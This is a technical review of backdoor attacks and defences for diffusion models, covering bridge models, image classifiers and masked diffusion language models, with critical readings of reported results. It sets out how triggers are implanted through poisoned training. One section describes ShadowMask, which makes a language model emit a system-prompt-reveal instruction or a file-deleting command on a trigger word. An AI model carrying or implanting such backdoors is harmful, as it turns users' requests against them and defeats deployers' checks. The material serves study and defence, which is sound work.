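A diffusion bridge starts from an image and is trained on pairs of an input x_1, such as a blurred photograph, and the desired output x_0. At intermediate times t, the network receives a_t x_1 + b_t x_0 + c_t ε, a blend of the two images with noise ε, and learns to recover x_0. BadDiffusion's poisoned process resembles a bridge because its mean moves from the target image to a photograph stamped with the trigger.

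Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MixBridge*, backdoored such a model by adding poisoned pairs to its training data. They stamp a trigger on the input, using the same mask formula as BadDiffusion, and pair it with a malicious output. The loss remains

‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − (x_t − x_0)/σ_t‖²

where σ_t is the noise scale. It needs no correction term because the bridge's own sampler expects to begin with a picture and replace it along the way. Qin and colleagues prove that an ideal bridge reproduces whatever pairs it learned.

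The trigger is also easier to deliver with bridges, because the user always supplies the starting image. In the scenario Qin and colleagues describe, someone deploys the poisoned model, and the attacker submits images containing the trigger to make it produce illegal or offensive images, which could cause legal trouble for the host.

The main experiment enlarged CelebA faces from 32 to 128 pixels. One backdoor replaced the face with another person's, and two others produced pornographic images. Each backdoor had ten possible target images, and the training data paired every marked input with the target closest to it in pixel values.

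With one backdoor in a single network, the success rate averaged 30 to 33% across all three attacks. The model had never learned two of them, so the implanted backdoor worked in roughly 90 to 98% of cases. Normal quality suffered badly, with FID rising from 73 to between 133 and 136. With all three backdoors, the success rate was 61% and FID was 161.

Qin and colleagues explain the damage with a theorem. A single network that learns several tasks follows a geometric average of their distributions:

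p̃(x_t | x_0) ∝ ∏_i p(x_t | x_0, i)^{p(i|z)}

Here i is a task, either normal use or one of the backdoors, and p(i|z) is the probability that the current image belongs to it. If the image clearly shows which task it belongs to, one exponent is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the average is essentially the right distribution and the tasks do not conflict. A small patch on a face may not make the task clear enough at every stage, especially when the outputs have to be so different.

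To solve this, they trained a separate network for each task and combined the outputs with a router, another network that sets the weights based on the input. With three backdoors, this mixture reached a success rate of 96% and an FID of 72, about the same as the clean single network's. But it contains four image networks instead of one, so part of the improvement may come from its size. The router also gave almost all the weight to the matching backdoor network when a trigger was present, which an inspector could notice. An extra loss that evens out the weights hid this pattern but raised FID to 86.

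### The same mechanism as copy protection

*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of normal and triggered inputs. Its bridge model restores an image only if the image carries a valid signature, and otherwise returns a fixed warning image. Half of the training examples pair a signed input with the correct output, and the other half pair an unsigned input with the warning. The owner does not release the program that makes the signatures, so someone who steals the weights should be unable to use them.

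On CelebA, Qin and colleagues tested four bridge models on enlarging, deblurring and inpainting. At most 0.06% of unsigned inputs gave a usable picture, and at most 0.25% of signed ones gave the warning. The loss in quality varied. For enlarging, FID rose from 12.7 to 16.2 with a variance-preserving bridge and from 13.4 to 28.6 with a variance-exploding one.

The variance-exploding bridge accepted every signed input and refused every unsigned one in all three tasks, whereas backdoors in NCSNs, which have the same type of schedule, were much less reliable. The difference may arise because a bridge starts from the signed picture itself, with no noise to hide the signature.

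A fixed signature offers little protection against a thief who has the weights. Qin and colleagues simulated a thief who also has 10,000 image pairs and searches, over 100 iterations, for a single pattern N that makes the network's output correct when added to every input. The recovered pattern produced usable pictures in 98.5% of cases for enlarging, 69% for inpainting and almost 100% for deblurring. They also give a proof that the thief recovers the true signature, but it assumes that images follow a Gaussian distribution and that the damage to them is reversible. Neither assumption holds for real photographs at low resolution, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

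GoodDiffusion therefore trains a second network to compute a different signature for each picture. The signed input is 90% original picture and 10% signature. The same search then produced usable pictures in at most 0.04% of cases. The protection is less complete than this figure suggests, because the figure depends on an error threshold. In the deblurring task, the thief's pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.5 decibels, compared with 28.9 for an authorised user and 5.9 for someone who received the warning. The search evidently recovered much of the picture, though at poor quality.

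### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model generates text by starting with a row of mask symbols and replacing them with tokens over many steps. During training, each token remains unmasked at time t with probability α_t and otherwise becomes the mask symbol m, and the network learns to predict the masked tokens. This process uses no Gaussian noise, so VillanDiffusion's derivation does not apply.

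Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, carried the idea over by changing what the tokens turn into. Two members of the team had also worked on VillanDiffusion. In their attack, ShadowMask, a poisoned example ends in a mixture of the mask and a trigger token g:

π′ = ρg + (1 − ρ)m

The number ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, unlike the function ρ̂(t) in VillanDiffusion. For a token x′ of the target text, the probabilities at time t are

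q′(z′_t | x′) = α_t x′ + (1 − α_t)π′

The token is therefore unchanged with probability α_t, replaced by the trigger with probability (1 − α_t)ρ, and masked with probability (1 − α_t)(1 − ρ). The mixture π′ corresponds to the shifted noise. BadDiffusion also gives the stamped photograph the weight 1 − α̂(t), but it uses its weights to blend pictures. A token can't be partly a trigger, so the weights here are probabilities.

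The ordinary loss measures how well the network predicts the original token wherever a mask stands. ShadowMask's loss also counts the positions that hold the trigger:

[−α̇_t/(1 − α_t)] Σ_ℓ 1{z′_ℓ is m or g} × [−log p_θ(x′_ℓ)]

The sum runs over positions ℓ, and α̇_t is the rate at which α_t changes. There is no correction term because the network predicts the missing word directly, so no part of the trigger has to be treated as noise.

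The experiments do not quite follow this derivation. Cao and colleagues set ρ to 1 in the main runs, so in the poisoned process every corrupted token becomes the trigger and none becomes a mask. But they test the model on a row of masks with a single trigger word, which they place at random in the first half and hold fixed. Generation therefore doesn't start from π′, and the trigger works more like a word in a prompt. The high success rates show that the changed training is effective, but they are weaker evidence that the shifted starting distribution is the reason. This form of activation is more convenient for an attacker, since anyone who can type the word can use it.

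Cao and colleagues trained a transformer with 139 million parameters on the text collections WikiText-103 and OpenWebText. The trigger "scooted" is meant to produce an instruction to reveal the system prompt, and "smirked" is meant to produce a command that deletes the user's files. An output counts as a success only if it begins with the exact target. For comparison, they poisoned the same share of texts in the same way but kept the ordinary masking process. Each range in the table covers both collections and both triggers.

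| Training | Method | 0.1% poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | ShadowMask | 79–100% | 100% | 93–100% | 100% |
| From scratch | Ordinary poisoning | 0–9% | 63–93% | 72–93% | 86–98% |
| Fine-tuning | ShadowMask | 34–90% | 88–98% | 90–100% | 91–98% |
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary poisoning | 0–1% | 0–37% | 2–84% | 41–91% |

ShadowMask is most advantageous when poisoned text is scarce or when the attacker fine-tunes only part of an existing model. But ordinary poisoning still succeeded in at least 86% of cases when 2.5% of the training texts were poisoned from the start, so Cao and colleagues go too far in calling it ineffective. Chou and colleagues' argument that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models evidently does not extend to this family.

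Neither method produced the target without the trigger. On WikiText-103, text generated freely by ShadowMask models trained from scratch had a perplexity of 12.1 to 12.8, compared with 11.7 for a clean one (lower is better). The clean model had trained for 100,000 steps and the ShadowMask models for 75,000, so the backdoor may not have caused the difference.

The number of sampling steps made no difference to the attack. One poisoned model produced the target every time at six settings ranging from 32 to 1,024 steps.

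The attack also worked on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that answers questions. After fine-tuning with small added matrices, the model produced the attacker's text in every triggered test. Another language model rated 82.0% of its ordinary answers acceptable, compared with 85.3% after clean fine-tuning.

### Attacking the learned representation

BadRSSD attacks self-supervised diffusion models whose features other programs use to classify images. Such a model cuts each image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and represents each patch by its 48 principal components. It adds noise to this representation and converts it back into an image. An autoencoder then compresses the noisy image, and a transformer recovers the clean latent.

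The trigger is a small square of random noise in the lower right corner. If Z_P is the description of a marked image and Z_T that of the target, the attack shifts the first onto the second:

Z_P + (Z_T − Z_P) = Z_T

The attack uses three losses alongside the shift. One keeps the two descriptions together as noise is added, another compares the decoded output with the target pixel by pixel, and the last spreads out the features of different images to make the backdoor harder to detect.

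The equations do not explain how the trigger activates the backdoor. After the shift, the marked image's description is identical to the target's, so it contains no trace of the trigger. A network that received only this input would learn to restore a noisy target, but not what to do with a marked photograph. The actual program must differ from the equations somehow, because removing the alignment loss reduced the success rate from 95% to 62%.

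Wang reports success rates of 87 to 95% for BadRSSD at a 5% poison rate across several datasets. Classification accuracy on normal images was at most 1.5 percentage points below a clean model's. The attack was less precise at reproducing a chosen picture, with a mean squared error (MSE) of 0.08 to 0.18. BadDiffusion's MSE in the same architecture was higher, at 0.16 to 0.22, which is far above its best results on a pixel-space DDPM. In a separate test on portraits, BadRSSD's MSE fell to 0.03 when half the data was poisoned.

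The success rate varied with the sampler, from 92% with the DDPM's own SDE sampler to 88% with DPM-Solver and 72% with DDIM. DPM-Solver and DDIM are both ODE samplers, so the distinction between SDE and ODE samplers does not explain the variation. Wang also tested four transformer-based networks, including two sizes of the diffusion transformer DiT. The largest gave the best results, with an MSE of 0.113 after the longest training, so replacing the usual U-Net with a transformer does not prevent a backdoor. ShadowMask's smaller language model is also a DiT.

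### Classifiers trained on generated images

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, studied a backdoor that passes from the attacker's model to another, unlike all the attacks above, where it stays in the model that the attacker trained. Many developers supplement scarce training photographs with generated images. The attacker publishes a generator that adds a faint pattern to every image of one class, such as golf balls. A developer uses these images, with their correct labels, to train a classifier, which learns to associate the pattern with the class. The attacker can then add the pattern to any picture to make the classifier label it a golf ball.

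The generator itself needs no trigger. The attacker adds a pattern to the golf balls in its training data and uses the ordinary diffusion loss, and the generator reproduces the pattern whenever someone asks for a golf ball. A BadDiffusion-type backdoor should not spread this way. Its target never appears in normal outputs, so a new model trained on those outputs could not learn the link between trigger and target.

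Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The table compares these classifiers' success rates with those of classifiers trained directly on marked real photographs. SIG is a regular striped pattern, COMBAT is a fine pattern computed separately for each image, and U-COMBAT is a smoother version shared by the whole class.

| Generator | Pattern | Success, marked real images | Success, generated images |
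|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space DDPM, CIFAR-10 | SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Pixel-space DDPM, CIFAR-10 | COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% |
| Pixel-space DDPM, CIFAR-10 | U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% |
| LDM, ten ImageNet classes | SIG | 75.6% | 66.8% |
| LDM, ten ImageNet classes | U-COMBAT | 74.5% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, same classes | SIG | – | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, same classes | U-COMBAT | – | 46.5% |

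Generators reproduce simple patterns better than fine ones. When the attacker marked only half of the target class, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 76% for SIG and 64% for COMBAT, because the generator reproduced the pattern less consistently. The developer would have little reason for suspicion, since the backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10 were slightly more accurate on normal pictures than one trained without generated images, at about 94.3% against 93.8%.

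An LDM loses more of the pattern than a pixel-space model. U-COMBAT kept 82% of its original success rate after passing through the DDPM and 69% after passing through the LDM, although the datasets and image sizes differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Lu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the autoencoder discards fine detail and denoising tends to smooth away whatever faint pattern remains. This supports the suspicion that compression contributed to the failure of image triggers in VillanDiffusion's LDM experiment, although a stop sign should survive compression better than a faint texture.

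Stable Diffusion barely learned the fine pattern in ordinary fine-tuning, with a success rate of 2.5%. Lu and colleagues raised this to 46.5% by computing a pattern that still worked after blurring, training the other classes on clean images to keep the pattern from appearing in them, and adding a loss that pushes the marked and clean versions apart. Without the clean training on other classes, the success rate was only 0.2%. The fine-tuned results are somewhat inflated because the test pictures carried stronger patterns than the training data (25/255 instead of 10/255 for U-COMBAT).

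### Diffusion models that clean a classifier's inputs

Some developers use a diffusion model to protect a classifier against adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that cause a wrong answer. The diffusion model adds enough noise to each incoming picture to drown out the changes, then removes the noise. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diff2, a backdoor for diffusion models used this way. The attack leaves the classifier unchanged, but the attacker's pictures still fool it after passing through the backdoored diffusion model.

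The attacker first computes a pattern r that misleads a substitute classifier on most images when mixed into them as x_r = (1 − α)x + αr, where α is its weight. A clean diffusion model would wash this pattern out. Diff2 therefore trains the model to preserve it:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + λ‖ε* − ε_θ(x_{r,t}, t)‖²

The second term is the ordinary loss for marked pictures, with its own noise ε* and a weight λ. The marked picture is both the starting point and the target, so the loss needs no correction term and the type of sampler should not matter. Li, Pang and colleagues report wrong answers for 82 to 83% of marked CIFAR-10 pictures with DDPM, DDIM, SDE and ODE versions of the defence, compared with 7 to 12% when the diffusion models are clean.

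The defence otherwise works almost as well as it does without the backdoor. With the DDPM, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on normal pictures and from 86.3% to 84.5% on ordinary adversarial examples.

The attack's success depends on the classifier behind the defence, which the attacker may not know. When a small ResNet was used as a substitute for that classifier, the attack caused errors on 78 to 79% of marked pictures in three other convolutional networks but only 35% in a vision transformer. When the attack targeted one particular wrong class, the transformer output that class 10.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Using three substitute classifiers instead of one raised this only to 12.7%.

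Li, Pang and colleagues also attacked robustness certification, which adds noise to a picture many times and uses the classifier's answers to prove that no change below a given size can alter the result. On CIFAR-10, the share of marked pictures with a correct, certified answer fell from 59.8% to 8.7% for changes of size 0.5 and from 46.7% to 17.4% for size 1.0. The 17.4% should not be higher than the 8.7%, because any picture certified for changes of 1.0 is also certified for 0.5. The two measurements may have used different noise levels, although the stated setting is the same. Both drops are still large, and the shares for unmarked pictures fell by only 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points.

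## Whether defences carry over between families

A user who downloads a diffusion model can try to block a backdoor during sampling, search the weights for a trigger, or retrain the model to remove the backdoor. Researchers built the earliest defences for pixel-space DDPMs. A defence should carry over to other families if it relies on something every such backdoor requires, such as the shift in the starting noise, but it may fail if it relies on a side effect of one loss or sampler.

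### Clipping during sampling

Inference-time clipping is the simplest defence, since it requires no retraining or knowledge of the trigger. At every step, the sampler clips values to the pixel range of −1 to 1. Chou and colleagues tested it only on the CIFAR-10 DDPM. The table gives their results for the stop sign trigger and the hat target.

| Poison rate | DDPM sampler, clipped: MSE | DDPM sampler, clipped: FID | UniPC, clipped: MSE | UniPC, clipped: FID | UniPC, unclipped: MSE |
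|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.176 | 14.3 | 0.233 | 185.2 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 0.167 | 8.3 | 0.0083 | 110.7 | 0.0250 |
| 10% | 0.166 | 7.5 | 0.0068 | 109.2 | 0.0123 |
| 20% | 0.168 | 8.1 | 0.0055 | 110.8 | 0.000125 |
| 50% | 0.162 | 7.6 | 0.0019 | 110.1 | 0.000073 |
| 90% | 0.148 | 7.7 | 0.0055 | 100.6 | 0.000089 |

When clipping is used with the DDPM's own sampler, the target almost never appears and normal images keep their quality. With UniPC, the backdoor still works and clipping ruins normal images. At low poison rates, clipping helped the attacker. For example, with the grey box trigger and the NoShift target at a 5% poison rate, it reduced the MSE between the generated images and the target from 0.0258 to 0.0012.

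UniPC's FID of 185 without any poisoned data means that clipping alone degrades the images. Chou and colleagues write that they clipped every intermediate state of the ODE samplers, but noisy states are not naturally confined to the range −1 to 1. Sampling starts from noise of variance 1, and 32% of its values lie outside that range. Clipping them roughly halves the variance, so the network receives images unlike any it saw in training.

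The original version of the defence, designed for BadDiffusion, clips the sampler's estimate of the clean image, [x_t − β̂(t)ε_θ]/α̂(t). A clean image has values between −1 and 1, so this hardly affects normal generation. The DDPM sampler's results in the table probably come from this version, since Chou and colleagues took their unclipped results for that sampler from the BadDiffusion experiments. If so, the two halves of the table differ in the sampler, the training loss and what was clipped.

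The mathematics of the estimate explains why clipping it stops BadDiffusion. For a poisoned image and the output that BadDiffusion trains the network to give, the estimate is approximately

y + [(1 − α̂)²/(2α̂)] r

At the first sampling step, where α̂ is about 0.006, this is the target plus 82 times the trigger. The sampler needs a value this large to keep the trigger at the right strength while α̂ is small. With clipping, the trigger shrinks at every step, and a quarter of the way through the run only about a tenth of it remains.

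For a backdoor trained with the ODE version of the loss, the same calculation gives

y − (1 − α̂) r

This estimate never differs from the target by more than the trigger, so clipping would change it much less. If the attacker also sets ρ̂(t) = β̂(t), the estimate is exactly y and clipping has no effect. Clipping the estimate would probably repair UniPC's normal images but leave the backdoor working, because the defence depends on an incidental property of the SDE loss.

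Even with the DDPM sampler, clipping is not fully reliable. With the grey box trigger and the Corner target, the MSE was 0.079 without poisoned data, 0.050 at a 20% poison rate and 0.013 at 90%. At the highest rate the backdoor mostly works despite clipping, although the model's poor image quality (an FID of 53) would make the tampering noticeable.

The evidence on ODE samplers is also weaker than it appears. For the stop sign and the hat, six of the nine configurations have identical results to the last digit at every poison rate. Different algorithms would not match this exactly, so the program probably ran one sampler under six names. The results for PNDM, another ODE sampler, seem to include runs without clipping, because its FID at a 70% poison rate is 8.1, about its normal value.

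In an NCSN with σ_T = 50, about 98% of the starting values lie outside the range of −1 to 1, so clipping the states would destroy almost all the information in them. Clipping the estimated image would make more sense, because its values should fall within that range. If the attacker used the SDE loss and a trigger that grows with the noise, the estimate would contain up to 25 times the trigger, and clipping should weaken the backdoor.

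To clip an LDM's latent codes, a defender would first have to measure the range of clean codes, because latent codes have no fixed range. Even then, clipping would probably do little against Chou and colleagues' attack on the LDM, which used the ODE loss.

### Recovering the trigger from the noisiest step

Trigger inversion is a search for a shift in the starting noise that makes the network behave as a backdoored one would. It requires the weights but no poisoned examples. Elijah, the method of An and colleagues, uses only step T, where the input is almost pure noise. It looks for a pattern τ that minimises

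‖average of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − λτ‖

Averaging over many draws of the noise ε cancels the noise and leaves the network's response to the shift. An and colleagues tried values of λ between 0 and 1 and chose 0.5, which gave the best detection. Theory gives the same value for BadDiffusion, whose network outputs the noise plus half the trigger at this step.

Elijah then adds τ to fresh noise and generates 16 images. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same picture each time, so the average distance between pairs of images should be small. Elijah also measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, because a clean model tends to produce poor, noisy images from shifted noise. It feeds both measurements to a classifier trained on clean models and models with other backdoors. If the defender has only clean models, Elijah uses a simple threshold instead.

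To remove the backdoor, An and colleagues fine-tuned the network to respond to shifted noise as a frozen copy responds to ordinary noise. This disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. They therefore added ordinary training on a tenth of the real images, or the same number of images generated by the model, and the two worked equally well. Ordinary fine-tuning on the real images alone left the attack's success rate close to 100%.

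An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The changes in the table are relative to the backdoored model before repair.

| Attack | Model and data | Detection accuracy | Change in success rate | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion | DDPM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff | DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 98% | −100% | +4% |
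| VillanDiffusion | DDPM with ODE samplers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −100% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion | NCSN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | −96% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion | LDM, CelebA-HQ | 100% | −100% | −31% |

Accuracy was still between 92% and 100% when the threshold was set using only clean models. After repair, only the NCSN kept a trace of its backdoor. An attack that originally succeeded 70% of the time would still succeed about 3% of the time. The FID changes are rough because An and colleagues generated only 2,048 images for each measurement.

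These results are better than the theory suggests for backdoors trained with the ODE loss. At step T, that loss trains the network to output ε + r, which is its input. A clean network also returns roughly its input at this step, because the input is almost all noise. If the clean network treats a shift as more noise, the two networks respond alike, and no choice of λ separates them. Real networks may respond less regularly to unfamiliar shifts, and Elijah does not need to find the exact trigger. Even so, Elijah has a weaker theoretical basis for these backdoors than for BadDiffusion.

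Elijah did much worse when a rival group retested it. In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested it against three attacks on CIFAR-10 models. For VillanDiffusion, they used EDM, a model that, like an NCSN, adds noise without shrinking the image.

| Attack and model | Clean models accepted | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM | 100% | 52% |
| TrojDiff, DDPM | 0% | 100% |
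| VillanDiffusion, EDM | 3% | 62% |

In the TrojDiff test, Elijah flagged every model, so it could not separate clean models from backdoored ones. For VillanDiffusion, it flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones. TrojDiff's network predicts only the noise, so the right λ for it is 0, and EDM normally runs with an ODE sampler. The failures therefore occurred where the theory would lead us to expect them.

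However, the retest may understate what Elijah can do. Mo and colleagues trained Elijah's classifier on 5 clean models and 50 backdoored ones that shared one trigger and target, whereas An and colleagues included every available model with a different attack. In a second test with thresholds based only on clean models, Elijah accepted between 50% and 68% of clean models. An and colleagues set their threshold to accept about 95%, so the retest probably did not reproduce their calibration.

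### Cancelling the unknown amount of trigger

Mo and colleagues designed TERD to work without knowing how much of the trigger the network adds to its output. Elijah sets this amount to 0.5, which they describe as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The value for BadDiffusion is actually about 0.5, but their criticism of using a fixed value is sound, because the right value depends on the attack and the defender does not know which attack was used.

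TERD's search adds a candidate trigger r to an image with two different draws of noise, ε_1 and ε_2. For each draw, it computes the error R, which is the network's output minus the noise actually added, and it minimises

‖R(ε_1) − R(ε_2)‖ − λ‖r‖

Here λ is only a weight. If r is the real trigger, both errors contain the same multiple of r, so subtracting one error from the other cancels it, whether the multiple is 0, 0.5 or 1. The second term prevents the search from converging on a blank trigger.

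The cancellation alone cannot separate clean models from backdoored ones. A clean network that treated every shift as noise would make the same error, r, for both draws and satisfy the first term for any r. Mo and colleagues report that the search on a clean model ends close to zero, so TERD also depends on how real networks respond to unfamiliar inputs.

The search for the trigger has two stages because the defender does not know the target either. The first uses the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost disappeared, and uses random noise in its place. The second runs a ten-step sampler from the candidate trigger and uses the resulting picture as the target. The first stage alone detected 89% of backdoored models but correctly passed only 33% of clean ones. The second alone detected 78% of backdoored models and passed every clean one, and the two stages together made no errors.

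TERD classifies a model by measuring how far the recovered trigger shifts the starting distribution. When the noise has variance 1, the divergence for each value is r_i²/2. A trigger that covers the whole image gives a high average divergence, while a small patch gives a high variance across the image. Unlike Elijah's image comparison, this test does not assume a single target image, so it suits attacks such as TrojDiff that target a whole class.

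Mo and colleagues report perfect detection for DDPMs, EDM, score-based models, an LDM trained on CelebA-HQ, and consistency models, which generate an image in one or a few steps. They used the same detector for all of them, although its training examples were CIFAR-10 models with a single BadDiffusion trigger and target. This is the best evidence that a defence can carry over between families. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train a CIFAR-10 model from scratch.

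Perfect scores do not show how close any family came to failing. Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean and 120 backdoored models on CIFAR-10, and even with no misses among the 120, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%. For the LDM, they used VillanDiffusion's released code with the eyeglasses trigger and cat target, which needed a 90% poison rate in Chou and colleagues' experiments. A backdoor implanted with less poisoned data might be harder to find.

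### Checking the starting noise

TERD can also check each starting noise before the model uses it. It rejects the noise if it is more likely under a Gaussian centred on the recovered trigger than under the ordinary Gaussian. The check takes about 0.003 seconds.

If the recovered trigger is exact, this is the best possible statistical test for the shift, and it is the same test that limits attacks on NCSNs. The defender can inspect all the starting noise the network receives, so an attacker cannot make a trigger that works reliably and still passes the test. This holds for all three families. In an LDM, the defender checks the latent noise and does not need the decoder. In an NCSN, the variance in both distributions must be σ_T² instead of 1.

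In practice, the defender has only an estimate of the trigger. The check recognises most triggered noise only if the estimate is closer to the real trigger than a blank one would be. Mo and colleagues report these average distances between the recovered and real triggers:

| Attack | Elijah | TERD |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| TrojDiff | 22.6 | 4.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.0 | 30.0 |

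At normal strength, a stop sign or grey box has a norm of at most 24, so a blank pattern is at most 24 away from it. The estimated triggers were on average 30 away from the real ones. If the real triggers had been at normal strength, at least one estimate would have been further off than a blank pattern, and the check should have missed most triggered inputs. Mo and colleagues report that it missed none, so the triggers in the EDM experiments were probably stronger than ordinary patches, perhaps because they scaled with the noise.

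Mo and colleagues also tested an attacker who weakens the trigger to avoid detection. With the trigger at a tenth of its normal strength, TERD became less reliable against TrojDiff, but the attack also badly damaged normal images because the clean and triggered noise overlapped. The statistical limit predicts this trade-off. Later attacks, including some with computed triggers, have weakened existing detectors, so a defence that works against stop signs and grey boxes may fail against newer triggers.

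### Defences against triggers in the prompt

Searching for a shift in the starting noise can't detect a text trigger, because a text trigger leaves that noise centred on zero. Mo and colleagues leave out text triggers because they consider them easy to stop by cleaning the text encoder or by human inspection. A clean encoder stops RickRolling, but not BadT2I or VillanDiffusion's caption attack, because both change the denoising network.

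Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for the effect of the trigger during generation instead. For a prompt c, they compare the noise predictions at neighbouring steps:

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c))

Wang and colleagues found that this difference is stable for ordinary prompts but rises sharply at certain steps when a trigger is present. An outside auditor can compute it from a log of the predictions, without the model's weights, but also needs about 500 clean samples to learn what is normal at each step. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations was not robust, so they adjust the threshold to the variance.

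The operator can then repair the model without knowing which word is the trigger. The repair program rewrites a flagged prompt in several ways that keep its content, including the trigger, and fine-tunes the network only around the suspicious steps. Across five attacks, Wang and colleagues report an 11% improvement in average detection accuracy over existing methods. The repair disabled 98.5% of triggered samples on average, with a mild loss of image quality. It may have worked less well against some attacks, since four scores of 100% and one of 92.5% would also average 98.5%.

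A well-trained backdoor need not cause these jumps. If the trigger always leads to one fixed image, an ideal network predicts the same noise at every step of an ODE sampler, so the difference between neighbouring predictions is zero. Similarly, a perfect backdoor that turns dogs into cats would give the same predictions as an ordinary request for a cat.

The jumps must therefore come from imperfect training or from some other part of the process, possibly guidance. Generating from the same backdoored weights with guidance turned off would show whether the jumps remain. If they disappeared, the defence would depend on a sampling setting, and an operator who changed that setting could lose the signal.

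A defender can make the same comparison in a DDPM or an NCSN, because their networks also predict noise or something equivalent. But the normal level of variation depends on the noise schedule, the number of steps and the fresh noise that an SDE sampler adds, so the defender would need a new baseline for each combination.

Other defences for text-to-image models are more closely tied to particular designs. According to Wang and colleagues, T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps that connect words to parts of the image, and NaviT2I looks for words that cause unusual changes in the network's activations early in generation. Neither method applies to an unconditional DDPM or NCSN, which has no prompt. UFID perturbs the input and checks whether the outputs remain too similar. It needs only the finished images, so it could work on any family. But like Elijah's image test, it works better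 against a backdoor with one fixed target than against one that changes a style or swaps an object.

Removing a text backdoor can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues point out that if an attacker has made "dog" produce zebras, a defence that erases the word's effect also erases the model's ability to draw dogs. Removing a shift from the starting noise does not cause this problem, because ordinary users never need the shifted noise.
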